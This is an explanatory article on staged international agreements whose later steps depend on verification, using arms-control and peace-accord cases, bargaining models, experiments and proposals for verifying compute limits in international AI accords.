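# Staged agreements whose later steps depend on verification

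## What a staged agreement is and how a later stage can fail to arrive

A staged agreement is one whose obligations begin in steps, at least one of which depends on a condition. The parties carry out the first step at once and leave a harder one until somebody has verified, for example, that weapons are gone, that a voter register is accurate, or that a monitoring method works. Arms-control treaties and peace settlements often take this form. The UN Security Council's 1991 ceasefire terms for Iraq made the end of an oil embargo conditional on verified disarmament, and the 2025 Gaza plan tied Israel's withdrawal to the disarming of Hamas. Commercial contracts also routinely include such conditions, for instance when one company agrees to buy another subject to a competition authority's approval, and contract lawyers have precise terms for them.

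### The parts

An invented treaty between two states, Astria and Belmark, illustrates the parts of a staged agreement. Each state has 200 missiles. On signing, both freeze their arsenals at 200 and exchange lists of where every missile stands. This begins the *interim stage*, when only the first obligations apply. Both states also promise to cut to 50 later. The cut is a *deferred commitment*, an obligation that a party accepts in principle but that does not bind until a later stage opens. The condition that opens the stage is the *trigger*, here a finding that both lists are complete. The *certifier*, the person or body entitled to declare the trigger met, is a commission of one member from each state and a neutral chair, who must agree unanimously. Both governments expect the finding within two years. If the commission makes no such finding, the freeze continues under the treaty's *default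 rule*, which settles what happens when the trigger stays unmet. The treaty ends after five years unless both states renew it. The end of the fifth year is the *long-stop date*, when the next stage opens or the agreement ends, whether or not the certifier has declared the trigger met.

A trigger has to be uncertain. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of an intergovernmental institute's model rules for commercial contracts, defines a "suspensive condition" as a future uncertain event that must occur before an obligation takes effect, and a "resolutive condition" as one that ends an obligation. A delivery date is neither, because the date is bound to come. If the event lies wholly within the discretion of the party who would be bound, there may be no obligation at all. Someone who will sell "if he decides to sell" has promised nothing. The choice of certifier therefore matters, because Belmark's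 promise to cut would be empty if Belmark alone could declare the lists complete.

How soon a certifier can act depends heavily on what it has to find. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) studies clauses that let someone other than the Security Council end the Council's measures. It divides each clause into an activator, a standard for the activator to apply, and the time before the termination takes effect. In 1995 the Council provided that certain sanctions would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords, a step anyone could observe. In 1999 it provided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden, and his death eventually made that condition impossible to meet.

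A long-stop date can end an agreement or start its next stage. In company sales, LexisNexis' *Long-stop date meaning* explains, it is the date by which the parties must have satisfied or waived every condition. If they miss it, the deal either ends automatically or one side gains a right to end it. The law firm Rödl (2026) presents these as options for drafters. A diplomatic long-stop date can instead start the next stage. The best-known example is in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. EEAS's *Annex V*, the agreement's implementation plan, set a "Transition Day" for eight years after the agreement took effect, or for the day on which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that all nuclear material in Iran remained in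 peaceful activities, whichever was earlier. A party that dislikes the later stage can therefore benefit from delay under the company-sale design, but not under the JCPOA design, where the stage is due after eight years even without the IAEA's report.

### Tightening and relaxing stages

The treaty between Astria and Belmark has a *tightening stage*, meaning a later stage that adds restrictions. Delay therefore leaves the parties freer than planned. Each year without a finding, 300 missiles that the two states had agreed to destroy remain in place.

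In a second version of the treaty, Belmark destroys 150 missiles at once, and Astria promises to lift an embargo on Belmark's exports when the commission confirms the destruction. Lifting the embargo is a *relaxing stage*, which removes restrictions or sanctions, so delay leaves a party more restricted than planned. The commission may be equally slow in both versions for the same reasons, but the delay suits whoever wants to keep missiles in the first and whoever wants to keep the embargo in the second. A claim that an agreement "fails safe" when verification does not come therefore means little without knowing whether the next stage imposes or lifts restrictions, and on whom.

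A single date can relax some obligations and tighten others. On the JCPOA's Transition Day, the EU was to lift further sanctions, and Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's inspection rights. Anyone judging the effect of a delay therefore has to consider each obligation separately.

The default rule can also change who benefits from deadlock. Normally a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a proposal to bring sanctions back. Under the resolution that put the JCPOA into effect, the old sanctions would return thirty days after a participating state reported significant non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them off. A veto could then only help the sanctions return. Some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference work on the Council's practice.

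### Compliance and readiness

*Compliance verification* means checking that a party is doing what it promised, as when the commission checks that Belmark has destroyed 150 missiles. *Readiness verification* means checking that the world is ready for the next stage. Suppose the cut to 50 had to wait for a sensor that could tell a live warhead from a dummy without revealing the warhead's design. Engineers would have to build it and the commission would have to be satisfied that it worked, and neither state's good behaviour could speed this up much.

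Under the UNIDROIT rules, a party's own performance is an obligation, not a condition, so failure to perform is a breach. If Belmark keeps its missiles, it is in breach and Astria knows whom to press. But if the sensor does not work, the later stage does not begin even though both states may have kept every promise, so there may be nobody to sanction.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies the idea to the most capable AI systems. He asks what conditions should be met before states relax limits on developing them. One of his candidates is progress in "preparedness", meaning AI safety research together with society's resilience to what AI may do. He observes that the methods for verifying such progress might overlap little with those for verifying the limits themselves. For example, inspectors who can count the chips in a data centre may be unable to help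 judge whether a more powerful system would be safe.

### Why verification does not arrive

Sometimes the certifier checks and finds that the condition does not hold. Verification is then complete, and the parties know the result. Cases in which no answer comes are harder, and they arise for five main reasons.

1. The method does not exist. Finke calls it an open problem how best to determine that preparedness has lowered the risk from AI enough for development to continue.
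2. A party refuses access. The IAEA, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, recall, required a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production; North Korea refused, and in 1993 gave notice that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.
3. Nobody can meet the standard of proof. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s could document the weapons they destroyed, but could not prove that none remained.
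4. The certifier deadlocks. The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, a fact-finder rather than a certifier, shows how one vote can stop such a body: in March 2024 a Russian veto ended its work, as Lederer, in *Russian veto brings an end to the UN panel*, reported, while the sanctions stayed in force.
5. A party gains by waiting. UNIDROIT gives the example of a firm that hires earth-moving equipment at a favourable rate until it can buy its own, and then turns down very attractive offers so as to keep the cheap hire.

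The fifth reason often looks like one of the others. If Belmark is content with the freeze, it can delay inspectors at the gate, have its commissioner vote no, or demand a stricter standard of proof for the lists. From outside, each looks like an ordinary technical or procedural difficulty. UNIDROIT gives the case of a party that regrets its bargain and bribes the independent engineer whose approval is the condition. Its remedy is that a party who blocks a condition in bad faith may not rely on the condition's failure. That works where a court can examine motives, but Astria would have to make its case to a commission on which Belmark holds a veto.

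Finke expects pressure both to relax and to keep the limits in an AI agreement. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the letter of a condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its intent. Other actors might spend resources on keeping the limits even after safe development had become possible. If the condition were an absence of AI-related incidents, they could cause incidents to stop it from being met.

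### Four outcomes

A later stage can open on time, open late, be postponed indefinitely, or never open because the agreement collapses. In the missile treaty, the later stage opens on time if the commission reports within the expected two years and the cuts begin. If the commission reports in the fourth year, the stage is late. If the two states renew the freeze in the fifth year and again in the tenth, with no finding and no new date for one, the interim stage has become indefinite, even if it is still called interim. The agreement collapses if Belmark builds a 201st missile and Astria follows, so that even the first obligations lapse. In the third year, nobody can tell from the calendar alone whether the later stage is late or indefinitely postponed.

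The JCPOA passed through several of these conditions, and the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement* gives the dates. The agreement took effect on 18 October 2015. Its next stage depended on the IAEA verifying Iran's nuclear steps and began 90 days later, on 16 January 2016, when most EU and UN sanctions ended. The United States withdrew in May 2018. Transition Day came on schedule on 18 October 2023, but the EU, citing Iran's non-compliance, kept the sanctions it had been due to lift. A set of UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme did expire that month, according to USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. The UN sanctions that had ended in 2016 returned on 28 September 2025, twenty days before all remaining UN and EU sanctions were due to end. Judging the agreement by dates alone would count October 2023 as a success, so it is better to check which obligations the parties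 performed.

According to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, most framework peace agreements plan for a ceasefire, then a political transition in which the former enemies run the state together, then structural reform, but progress from one phase to the next is rarely smooth.

### Why parties sign anyway

Astria and Belmark can agree today to stop building missiles. They cannot yet agree to destroy any, because neither trusts the other's list of missiles. If they waited until they could agree on both steps, both would keep building in the meantime. A staged agreement lets them freeze production now and put in writing that the freeze is meant to lead to destroying missiles.

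A mediator on the Kluwer Mediation Blog writes that an interim agreement may be as far as the parties are willing or able to go at the time. The British Academy's *The peace agreements that could help conflicts today* notes that negotiators often have to agree compromises in stages, even though they can usually win support for them only as a whole. Research at Notre Dame, summarised in the Lucy Institute's *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords*, finds that deals on limited sets of issues can build trust among negotiators and ease the way to a full accord. However, parties already close to a settlement are presumably also readier to sign a partial deal, so the partial deal may not have caused the full accord.

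Galbraith adds that a state with doubts about a measure is more willing to let it pass if there is an easy way to end it later, and that whoever can end it gains leverage while the others carry it out.

A government may also have a less creditable motive for deferring a commitment. It has to do little on the day of signing, and if it expects the trigger never to be met, it can promise almost anything. The vague terms that made signing possible then make the later stage unlikely. Interim obligations are therefore better evidence of a party's intentions than deferred ones, because the party has to comply with them from the first day.

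### Why AI accords are likely to be staged

States negotiating over AI would be in much the same position as Astria and Belmark, with an added technical difficulty. Many proposals rest on a *compute cap*, an upper limit on the computation that a developer may use to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. To check a cap, inspectors have to know where the specialised chips are and how their owners are using them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as currently deployable, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier judgement that the highest levels of assurance, which include monitoring designed to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". States could therefore sign a stage that relies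 on declarations and visits well before they could sign one that has to work against determined cheating. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests developing the stronger methods within export controls, where they would be useful immediately and could later support a broader agreement.

Better verification methods would address only one of the five reasons a later stage can fail to arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which cause refused access and deadlock.

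The politics also point towards stages, because rivals can agree to talk long before they agree on any limit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. Existing proposals for what might follow differ on whether later stages should tighten or relax the limits. Scher and colleagues sketch a tightening path, in which the caps come after the parties have tested verification. Finke would impose the cap first and settle the conditions for raising it later.

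Delay also makes a fixed compute cap less restrictive. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would go on improving AI systems under the cap, so it would permit more capable systems the longer the interim stage lasts. A missile freeze does not loosen in this way, because a limit of two hundred missiles still permits only two hundred after five years.

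## Deciding whether to agree in stages or wait

If the parties wait until they can sign the whole agreement, they lose any benefits the interim stage would have brought. A party can lose more by signing early if it gives up something valuable on the first day in return for a later stage that never begins.

### What a staged agreement is worth

Suppose a staged agreement brings Astria a benefit of 1 in every year of the interim stage and 4 in every year of the final stage. Astria's *discount factor* is 0.9, which means that a benefit due next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today. A final stage that lasts for good is then worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, or 40 on the day it opens. Each year there is a chance *h* that the certifier declares the trigger met, and the final stage then begins the following year. The value *V* of the agreement is this year's benefit plus the discounted value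 of what comes next:

V = 1 + 0.9 × [h × 40 + (1 − h) × V]

Solving for V gives:

V = (1 + h × 0.9 × 40) / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − h))

| Yearly chance of verification | Average wait | Value of the agreement | Value after an upfront concession of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 31.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 19.3 | −5.7 |
| 0 | no end | 10 | −15 |

If Belmark asks for a concession worth 25 at signing, such as closing a missile factory that Astria could not easily rebuild, Astria should agree only in the first case. The break-even chance is about 0.11, which corresponds to an average wait of nine years. In practice *h* is an estimate, often a poor one, so a government that puts it near 0.11 cannot be sure whether it gains or loses by signing.

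The table compares signing with having no agreement. Astria could also wait and make the concession on the day the final stage opens. If *h* is still 0.3, waiting is worth 10.9, compared with 6.9 for signing now. By signing, Astria would gain only 2.7 from the interim years and lose 6.8 by handing over the 25 early. A large upfront concession makes sense only if signing has another benefit. Belmark may refuse to offer the same terms later, or verification may come sooner because inspectors have access and both governments are working on the method. If the yearly chance of verification would drop below about 0.09 without an interim agreement, Astria does better to sign.

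Without an upfront concession, the choice is much easier. Signing gives Astria 1 a year that it would otherwise miss, so it is better than waiting as long as the interim stage does not slow verification.

### Why small first steps can help

So far Astria has known what Belmark intends. Usually it does not, and the oldest argument for staging is that small steps let it find out at little risk. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, quote the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 version. Two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives as much, and each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they split the sum into many small gifts, each can "try the other's good faith for a small price", and neither ever risks more than one gift.

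Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled this as a long partnership in which neither partner knows the other's type. The partners set the stakes together, and each then decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson studied an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither partner gains by departing alone) in which the stakes start small. *Starting Small and Commitment* examines the best equilibria of such a partnership. In these, the stakes generally grow over time, good and bad types separate quickly, and two good types can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. The types do not separate as quickly in Watson's 1999 result, which adds a strong condition about renegotiation. A timetable that the parties can rewrite may therefore reveal bad faith more slowly than a fixed one.

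A small first step tests the other side only if cheating on it is worth something. Suppose a partner who plans to cheat can do so only once, gaining an amount equal to that year's stakes, and gains nothing before then. With a discount factor of 0.9, this partner will wait another year whenever next year's stakes are more than 11% higher. If the stakes are due to jump from 10 to 50, it will comply fully until they do. In the missile treaty, Belmark's compliance with the freeze would then be little evidence of whether it will destroy 150 missiles.

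*Starting Small*, an experiment on the prisoners' dilemma, rests on similar reasoning. In this game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If the same two people play twice, and some people are willing to cooperate with a partner who is likely enough to cooperate too, the stakes should be larger in the second round, but not too much larger.

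Marx and Matthews (2000) found a different condition, which concerns the last step. Duffy and colleagues illustrate it with a three-player game. Each player has six chips, worth 10 cents apiece if kept. Each chip put into a common account pays every player 5 cents, and the twelfth adds a bonus of 10 cents each, so a full account pays everyone 70 cents. With only one round, no player will put in more than two chips, because even two chips that complete the account cost the player 20 cents and return 20. Three players giving two each cannot reach twelve, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing.

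With four rounds, and the total announced after each, the players can fill the account if each gives one chip a round and stops for good when the total falls short. A player who keeps to this plan ends with 90 cents. One who stops in round one ends with 70 cents, in round two 75, in round three 80 and in round four 85. The plan depends on the bonus. In the last round, a player who withholds a chip saves 10 cents but loses 15. Without the bonus, the player would lose only 5, so everyone would withhold. Expecting that, nobody would have a reason to give in round three either, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier round.

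In a staged agreement, completing the last step has to bring a benefit of its own. If Astria eases its embargo a little for every missile Belmark destroys, Belmark may stop near the end, when keeping the next missile is worth more to it than a slightly looser embargo. Belmark has a reason to finish if Astria holds back a benefit until Belmark has destroyed its last missile.

However, the result depends on favorable assumptions. Contributions are irrevocable, and everyone learns the exact total after each round, so compliance verification works from the first day. Even then, contributing nothing remains an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach. The results in *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* are even less favorable to contributing in steps. In its model, parties who act separately give up large projects that would have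 been worth completing, and take too long over those they do complete.

### What happened in the laboratory

In July 2010, 256 people, most of them students at Renmin University of China in Beijing and at nearby universities, played a coordination game in groups of four. In each period, every player received 20 points and could either give a required amount to the group or give nothing. If all four gave, each got back twice that amount. If anyone held back, those who had given lost what they gave. A player who expected the other three to give had no reason to hold back, so the main obstacle was fear that someone else would refuse.

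The experimenters randomly assigned groups to different paths. Some groups faced the highest amount, 14 points in most sessions, for all twelve periods. Others started at 2 points for six periods and then jumped to 14. A third set went up two points at a time, from 2 to 12, and then to 14. Each path had 18 groups. Ten more groups faced the highest amount throughout but received a larger fee for turning up, as a check on the effect of wealth.

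In the last period, 11 of the 18 gradual groups succeeded, compared with six of the groups that had jumped and three of the groups that had started high. The difference between the gradual groups and those that started high is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01, averaged over the six high-stake periods). The difference between the gradual groups and those that jumped is less certain (p = 0.06).

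The groups that started low did equally well at first, with about 70% succeeding in the early periods. When the amount jumped from 2 to 14, fewer than half of the groups that had just succeeded did so again, compared with over 90% of the gradual groups. The jump cut individual giving by only about 15 percentage points, but one refusal made a group of four fail, and a group that had failed once rarely recovered. The experimenters attribute this to players learning about the amounts they have seen others pay. Somebody who has watched three partners pay 12 has good reason to expect them to pay 14, but little reason if they have only ever paid 2. Similarly, an easy interim stage may prepare the parties poorly for a hard final one.

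The confidence also did not last when players changed groups. In the first period after the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups at the highest amount, 86.1% of players from gradual groups gave, compared with 73.9% of the others. The difference disappeared almost immediately, as players found that their new partners did not always give.

Duffy and colleagues used the chip game to test the case in which cheating does pay. Their Pittsburgh experiment had 240 participants, 60 in each of four versions: one round or four, with or without the completion bonus. Everyone played 15 games, and partners changed between games. With the bonus, groups gave an average of 6.51 chips over four rounds and 3.02 in a single round. None of the 300 single-round groups filled the account, while 38 of the 300 four-round groups did. Giving declined with experience in both versions, and the four-round groups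 averaged 4.97 chips in the last five games.

Dividing the task into steps roughly doubled what people gave, but the experiment gives much less support to the theories of why it should. Without the bonus, Marx and Matthews would expect no difference between one round and four, yet groups gave 5.16 chips over four rounds and 2.65 in one. Schelling's explanation depends on people seeing what the others have done, so Duffy and colleagues recruited another 60 people to play four rounds without a bonus and without learning the total until the end. They gave 4.15 chips, clearly more than in the single round and not reliably different from the 5.16 given by those who could see the running total.

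Players who could see the total responded to it. With the bonus, they gave in 37.7% of cases after others had given and in 14.1% after others had not. But Duffy and colleagues suspect much of the overall increase came from having four occasions to give instead of one. A player who means to give nothing can only make a mistake by giving, and some players still gave when nobody else had.

Because the experimenters assigned people at random, the differences come from the rules of the game and not from who chose to play it. Studies of partial peace deals rarely have this advantage. An experiment can also discredit an explanation, and Duffy and colleagues' treatment without feedback gave some evidence against Schelling's.

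Neither experiment can give a success rate for treaties. The Beijing players earned about three dollars on average and the Pittsburgh players $15.25, for about an hour at a computer. They acted alone, with no legislature or army to persuade, and the strangers they played with could not punish them afterwards. The most important differences from a treaty are that the computer reported results without error and nobody grew stronger by playing. The Beijing result is most relevant when two governments both want to reach the final stage but doubt each other. If each would gain by cheating, the Pittsburgh result is more relevant, and 87% of groups in that experiment never finished, even with the bonus and four rounds.

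### When a party prefers to stop halfway

Small steps also create the risk that a party will collect its early gains and then stop, or demand better terms for going on, because the other side cannot recover what it has already given. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. Duffy and colleagues summarise a model by Compte and Jehiel (2004) in which two players take turns either to add to a project or to end it. Each contribution also raises what the other player would get by ending the project immediately. Too large a contribution makes ending the project more attractive than continuing, which limits how much a player can sensibly give at a time. As in Marx and Matthews, nobody gives anything unless completion brings a jump in benefits. The model assumes that each player can work out when the other would rather stop, but governments often misjudge this.

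The calculation for Astria shows what happens when they misjudge it. Suppose Belmark receives 3 a year in the interim stage and 2 a year in the final stage, perhaps because it values the missiles it keeps under the freeze. The final stage is then worth 20 to Belmark on the day it opens, and an interim stage that never ended would be worth 30. The agreement is worth 22.7 to Belmark at *h* = 0.3 and 26.9 at *h* = 0.05.

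Belmark gains by signing whether or not it wants the final stage, so Astria can't tell from its signature which is true. Once the treaty is in force, Belmark gains 4.2 if it can lower the yearly chance from 0.3 to 0.05, so it will obstruct verification as long as its losses from doing so are below 4.2. The same change lowers the treaty's value to Astria by 12.6, from 31.9 to 19.3. If Astria gave up 25 at signing, the treaty is now worth less to it than what it gave up.

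Astria could make the final stage more attractive to Belmark by passing it 1.5 a year once that stage opens. Belmark would then get 3.5 a year in the final stage and have a reason to speed up verification. At *h* = 0.3, the agreement would be worth 20.9 to Astria, slightly more than the 19.3 it is worth if Belmark obstructs, but no longer enough to justify a concession of 25. Astria would do better to find this out before signing, by estimating each party's yearly benefit in each stage.

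A party may also delay because it wants better terms for the final stage. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, then enforce it through a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which the prospect of losing future cooperation deters each from cheating. Fearon agrees with the general view among earlier political scientists that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, but only as it applies to enforcement. If a deal is going to last, each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will matter for longer.

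This helps explain why a short interim agreement can be easier to sign than a permanent one, since bad terms do less harm if they last only two years. However, if the parties have left the terms of the final stage vague, a party that is comfortable in the interim stage loses little by holding out. Fearon's model does not cover the case where no trustworthy verification method exists yet, in which delay may have nothing to do with bargaining.

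### When the interim stage shifts power

When two equal parties make a promise, one may break it after becoming stronger. Suppose Astria and Belmark share benefits worth 10 a year. If they fell out today, Astria could secure 4 a year permanently, worth 40 in all. But the interim stage lets Belmark rebuild its economy, so after a year Astria could secure only 2 a year, worth 20. Belmark promises to keep sharing equally, but Astria expects it to use its new strength to demand more.

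Astria would stay in the agreement through the first year only if Belmark offered it at least 22 in that year (40 − 0.9 × 20 = 22), but there are only 10 to share. Astria will therefore refuse the agreement, or break it while it still can, even though conflict leaves both worse off. Bargaining theorists call this a *commitment problem*. It can arise even when neither side is mistaken about the other, because Belmark cannot commit now to how it will act later.

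If the same shift takes ten years, with the value of Astria's position falling from 40 to 38 in the first year, Astria needs only 5.8 that year (40 − 0.9 × 38), which Belmark can easily offer. Staging helps when it breaks a shift of power into steps small enough for the side gaining power to compensate the other, but it makes matters worse when most of the shift comes in the first stage. The argument loses its force if a third party can enforce the original terms, or if the gains from the interim stage cannot be turned into bargaining power.

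Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if power would shift because one side arms in secret, monitoring can in principle solve the problem completely. The other side would see the cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it risks nothing by signing. In their model, a deal is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring does not help with gains that the agreement itself allows, such as Belmark's economic recovery, because there is no cheating to detect.

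### When monitoring exposes the monitored side

Good monitoring can make a deal possible, yet states seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement has to be transparent enough to reassure the monitoring side without making the monitored side unsafe, and sometimes no level of inspection achieves both.

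In the model Belmark may arm and Astria may monitor it. Belmark will not cheat if what it stands to lose is at least as large as what it expects to gain:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × G

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that a year's effort to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that Astria detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the effort. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides by avoiding conflict, which is the most Astria can offer Belmark as a reward and later withdraw. *G* is how much better off Belmark would be if it were armed than if it were caught.

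In an invented example, the disputed benefits are worth 1 a year, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Conflict would leave Astria with 4 and Belmark with 3, so *S* is 3. A newly armed Belmark would have 9, so *G* is 6. If λ is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1, Astria needs at least a 38% chance each year of detecting an unfinished effort. If its satellites and spies can provide that, the two need no inspectors and can have what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

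If they cannot, Belmark has to admit inspectors, and what the inspectors see may improve Astria's prospects in a conflict. With the same numbers, once inspections raise conflict's value to Astria from 4 to more than about 5.3, the deal can no longer give both sides enough to stay in it. Astria would do better to use what it has learned than to keep to the deal, and Belmark foresees this and keeps the inspectors out.

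The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and states than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, but weapons could be made on a small scale at many military bases, so inspectors would have to look into all of them. Inspections also do less harm to an open society than to a secretive one, which has more to hide besides the weapons. When a technology has civilian uses, compliance is harder to tell from cheating, and, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*, states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses along with the military ones.

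Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, so its obstruction was poor evidence that it had the weapons. The United States had failed to see the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so it took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment.

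Their other cases suggest where agreements succeed. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ widely in period and type of weapon, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, the cases cover only three settings and are not a sample of all negotiations.

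The model simplifies in ways that matter for a staged agreement. Its monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, whereas a real certifier can make both mistakes. Inspections in the model also cost nothing. Only one side can arm in the main version, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

The trade-off gives negotiators a practical reason to agree in stages, because they can begin with limits that each side can check from outside and leave those that need inspectors for later. But the later stage still has to meet both requirements, and time alone does not make inspections less revealing. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a first round failed while they saw the trade-off as severe, and a deal with inspections became possible once they saw it as mild. In a later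 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

A drafter can test for this before signing by asking each side which inspections the later stage would require and whether it would accept them today. If a side would refuse, the estimate of *h* should depend on what could change its mind during the interim stage, such as a less intrusive instrument or a new government.

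## Estimating how long verification will take

Whether Astria should sign depends on *h*, the yearly chance that the certifier declares the trigger met. Astria's government has to estimate *h* before anyone has tried to verify anything under the treaty. It can start from how long similar obligations took to verify elsewhere, adjust for what is unusual about its own case, and revise the estimate each year after signing.

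### Starting from comparable agreements

For peace settlements, the most useful record is the Peace Accords Matrix, a database at the University of Notre Dame. In *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012* (2015), Joshi, Quinn and Regan introduced its yearly data on 34 comprehensive agreements negotiated in civil wars. They divided the agreements' contents into 51 kinds of provision, such as disarmament, prisoner releases and electoral reform. For each year after signing, they coded the implementation of each provision as not started, minimal, intermediate or complete. They followed each agreement for up to ten years, stopping earlier if the war resumed.

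The parties completed half of all provisions and made minimal or no progress on another 28%. Ceasefires, prisoner releases and amnesties were among the provisions they completed most often, while judicial reform and the return of refugees were among those they completed least often. Disarmament and demobilisation ranked in the middle, and army and police reform ranked lower.

International verification also ranked high and usually began within the first few years. But that provision covers setting up the monitors, not confirming that the weapons are gone. If a later stage depends on disarmament, the record on disarmament is a better basis for the estimate. Disarmament ranked in the middle, which suggests a roughly even chance of completion within ten years.

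Two patterns could produce that figure. If every agreement had about a 7% chance of being completed each year, half would be complete after ten years. Or half the agreements might have a 30% chance each year and the other half no chance at all, in which case 49% would be complete after ten years. Under the first pattern, an unfinished agreement is as likely to be completed in the ninth year as in the first, but under the second, most agreements that will ever be completed are completed early, so one that has gone many years without completion is more likely never to be completed.

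The available evidence on timing favours the second pattern. At 7% a year, only 13% of the completions in the first ten years would come in year one, compared with 31% under the second pattern. Where former enemies agreed to share military power, about 45% of implementation came in the first year. But sharing out command posts is probably quicker than handing over weapons, so a smaller share of disarmament may come in the first year.

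The drafter then has to adjust the estimate for the case at hand. The International Peace Institute found that implementation was more likely to fail where factions used violence to undermine the agreement and where neighbouring states helped them. It found no successful cases in places with valuable goods that were easy to sell, such as gems or timber. *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)* (Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2025) can help the drafter find similar promises because it separates components that earlier datasets combined, but it records what the parties agreed and not how long it took.

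The planned length of an agreement also matters. Colombia's 2016 accord has a 15-year plan, and monitors had produced eight comprehensive reports by the end of the seventh year, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute releases eighth report on Colombian peace agreement implementation*. A ten-year record would stop five years before the plan ends. The parties had asked the Kroc Institute, which runs the Peace Accords Matrix, to do this monitoring, according to the matrix's *Codebook for PAM Colombian Barometer data paper* (2025). Regular monitoring lets the parties judge progress by more than the time elapsed.

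### Sixteen years for a nuclear testing limit

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in five weeks, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. From 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit, but the arrangements for checking this would begin only with ratification. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, so the period of observing the limit without those arrangements lasted more than fourteen years.

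Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons. Working out its exact size was harder. Analysts measured the magnitude *M* of the seismic waves and calculated the yield *q*, in kilotons, from this formula:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B came from past tests, mainly in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so an explosion of the same size looks larger. The Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965.

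American analysts needed the true yields of a few Soviet tests to set the correction properly. The treaty required both sides to exchange that information, but only on ratification, and some senators would not ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988. Putting the exchange in the interim stage would have avoided this deadlock. Drafters who rely on untried methods for monitoring AI could likewise use the interim stage to exchange the data those methods need.

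Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that, without the data, the Air Force's scientific reviewers settled in 1977 on a correction about half as large as the seismic evidence suggested. The reviewers wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, but this made tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

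Defense Department witnesses also told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The method had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, meaning that 95% of measurements would fall between half and twice the true yield. A 300-kiloton test therefore had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below, and about the same chance of registering above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave, since three independent measurements, each with a factor of 2, give a combined factor of about 1.5.

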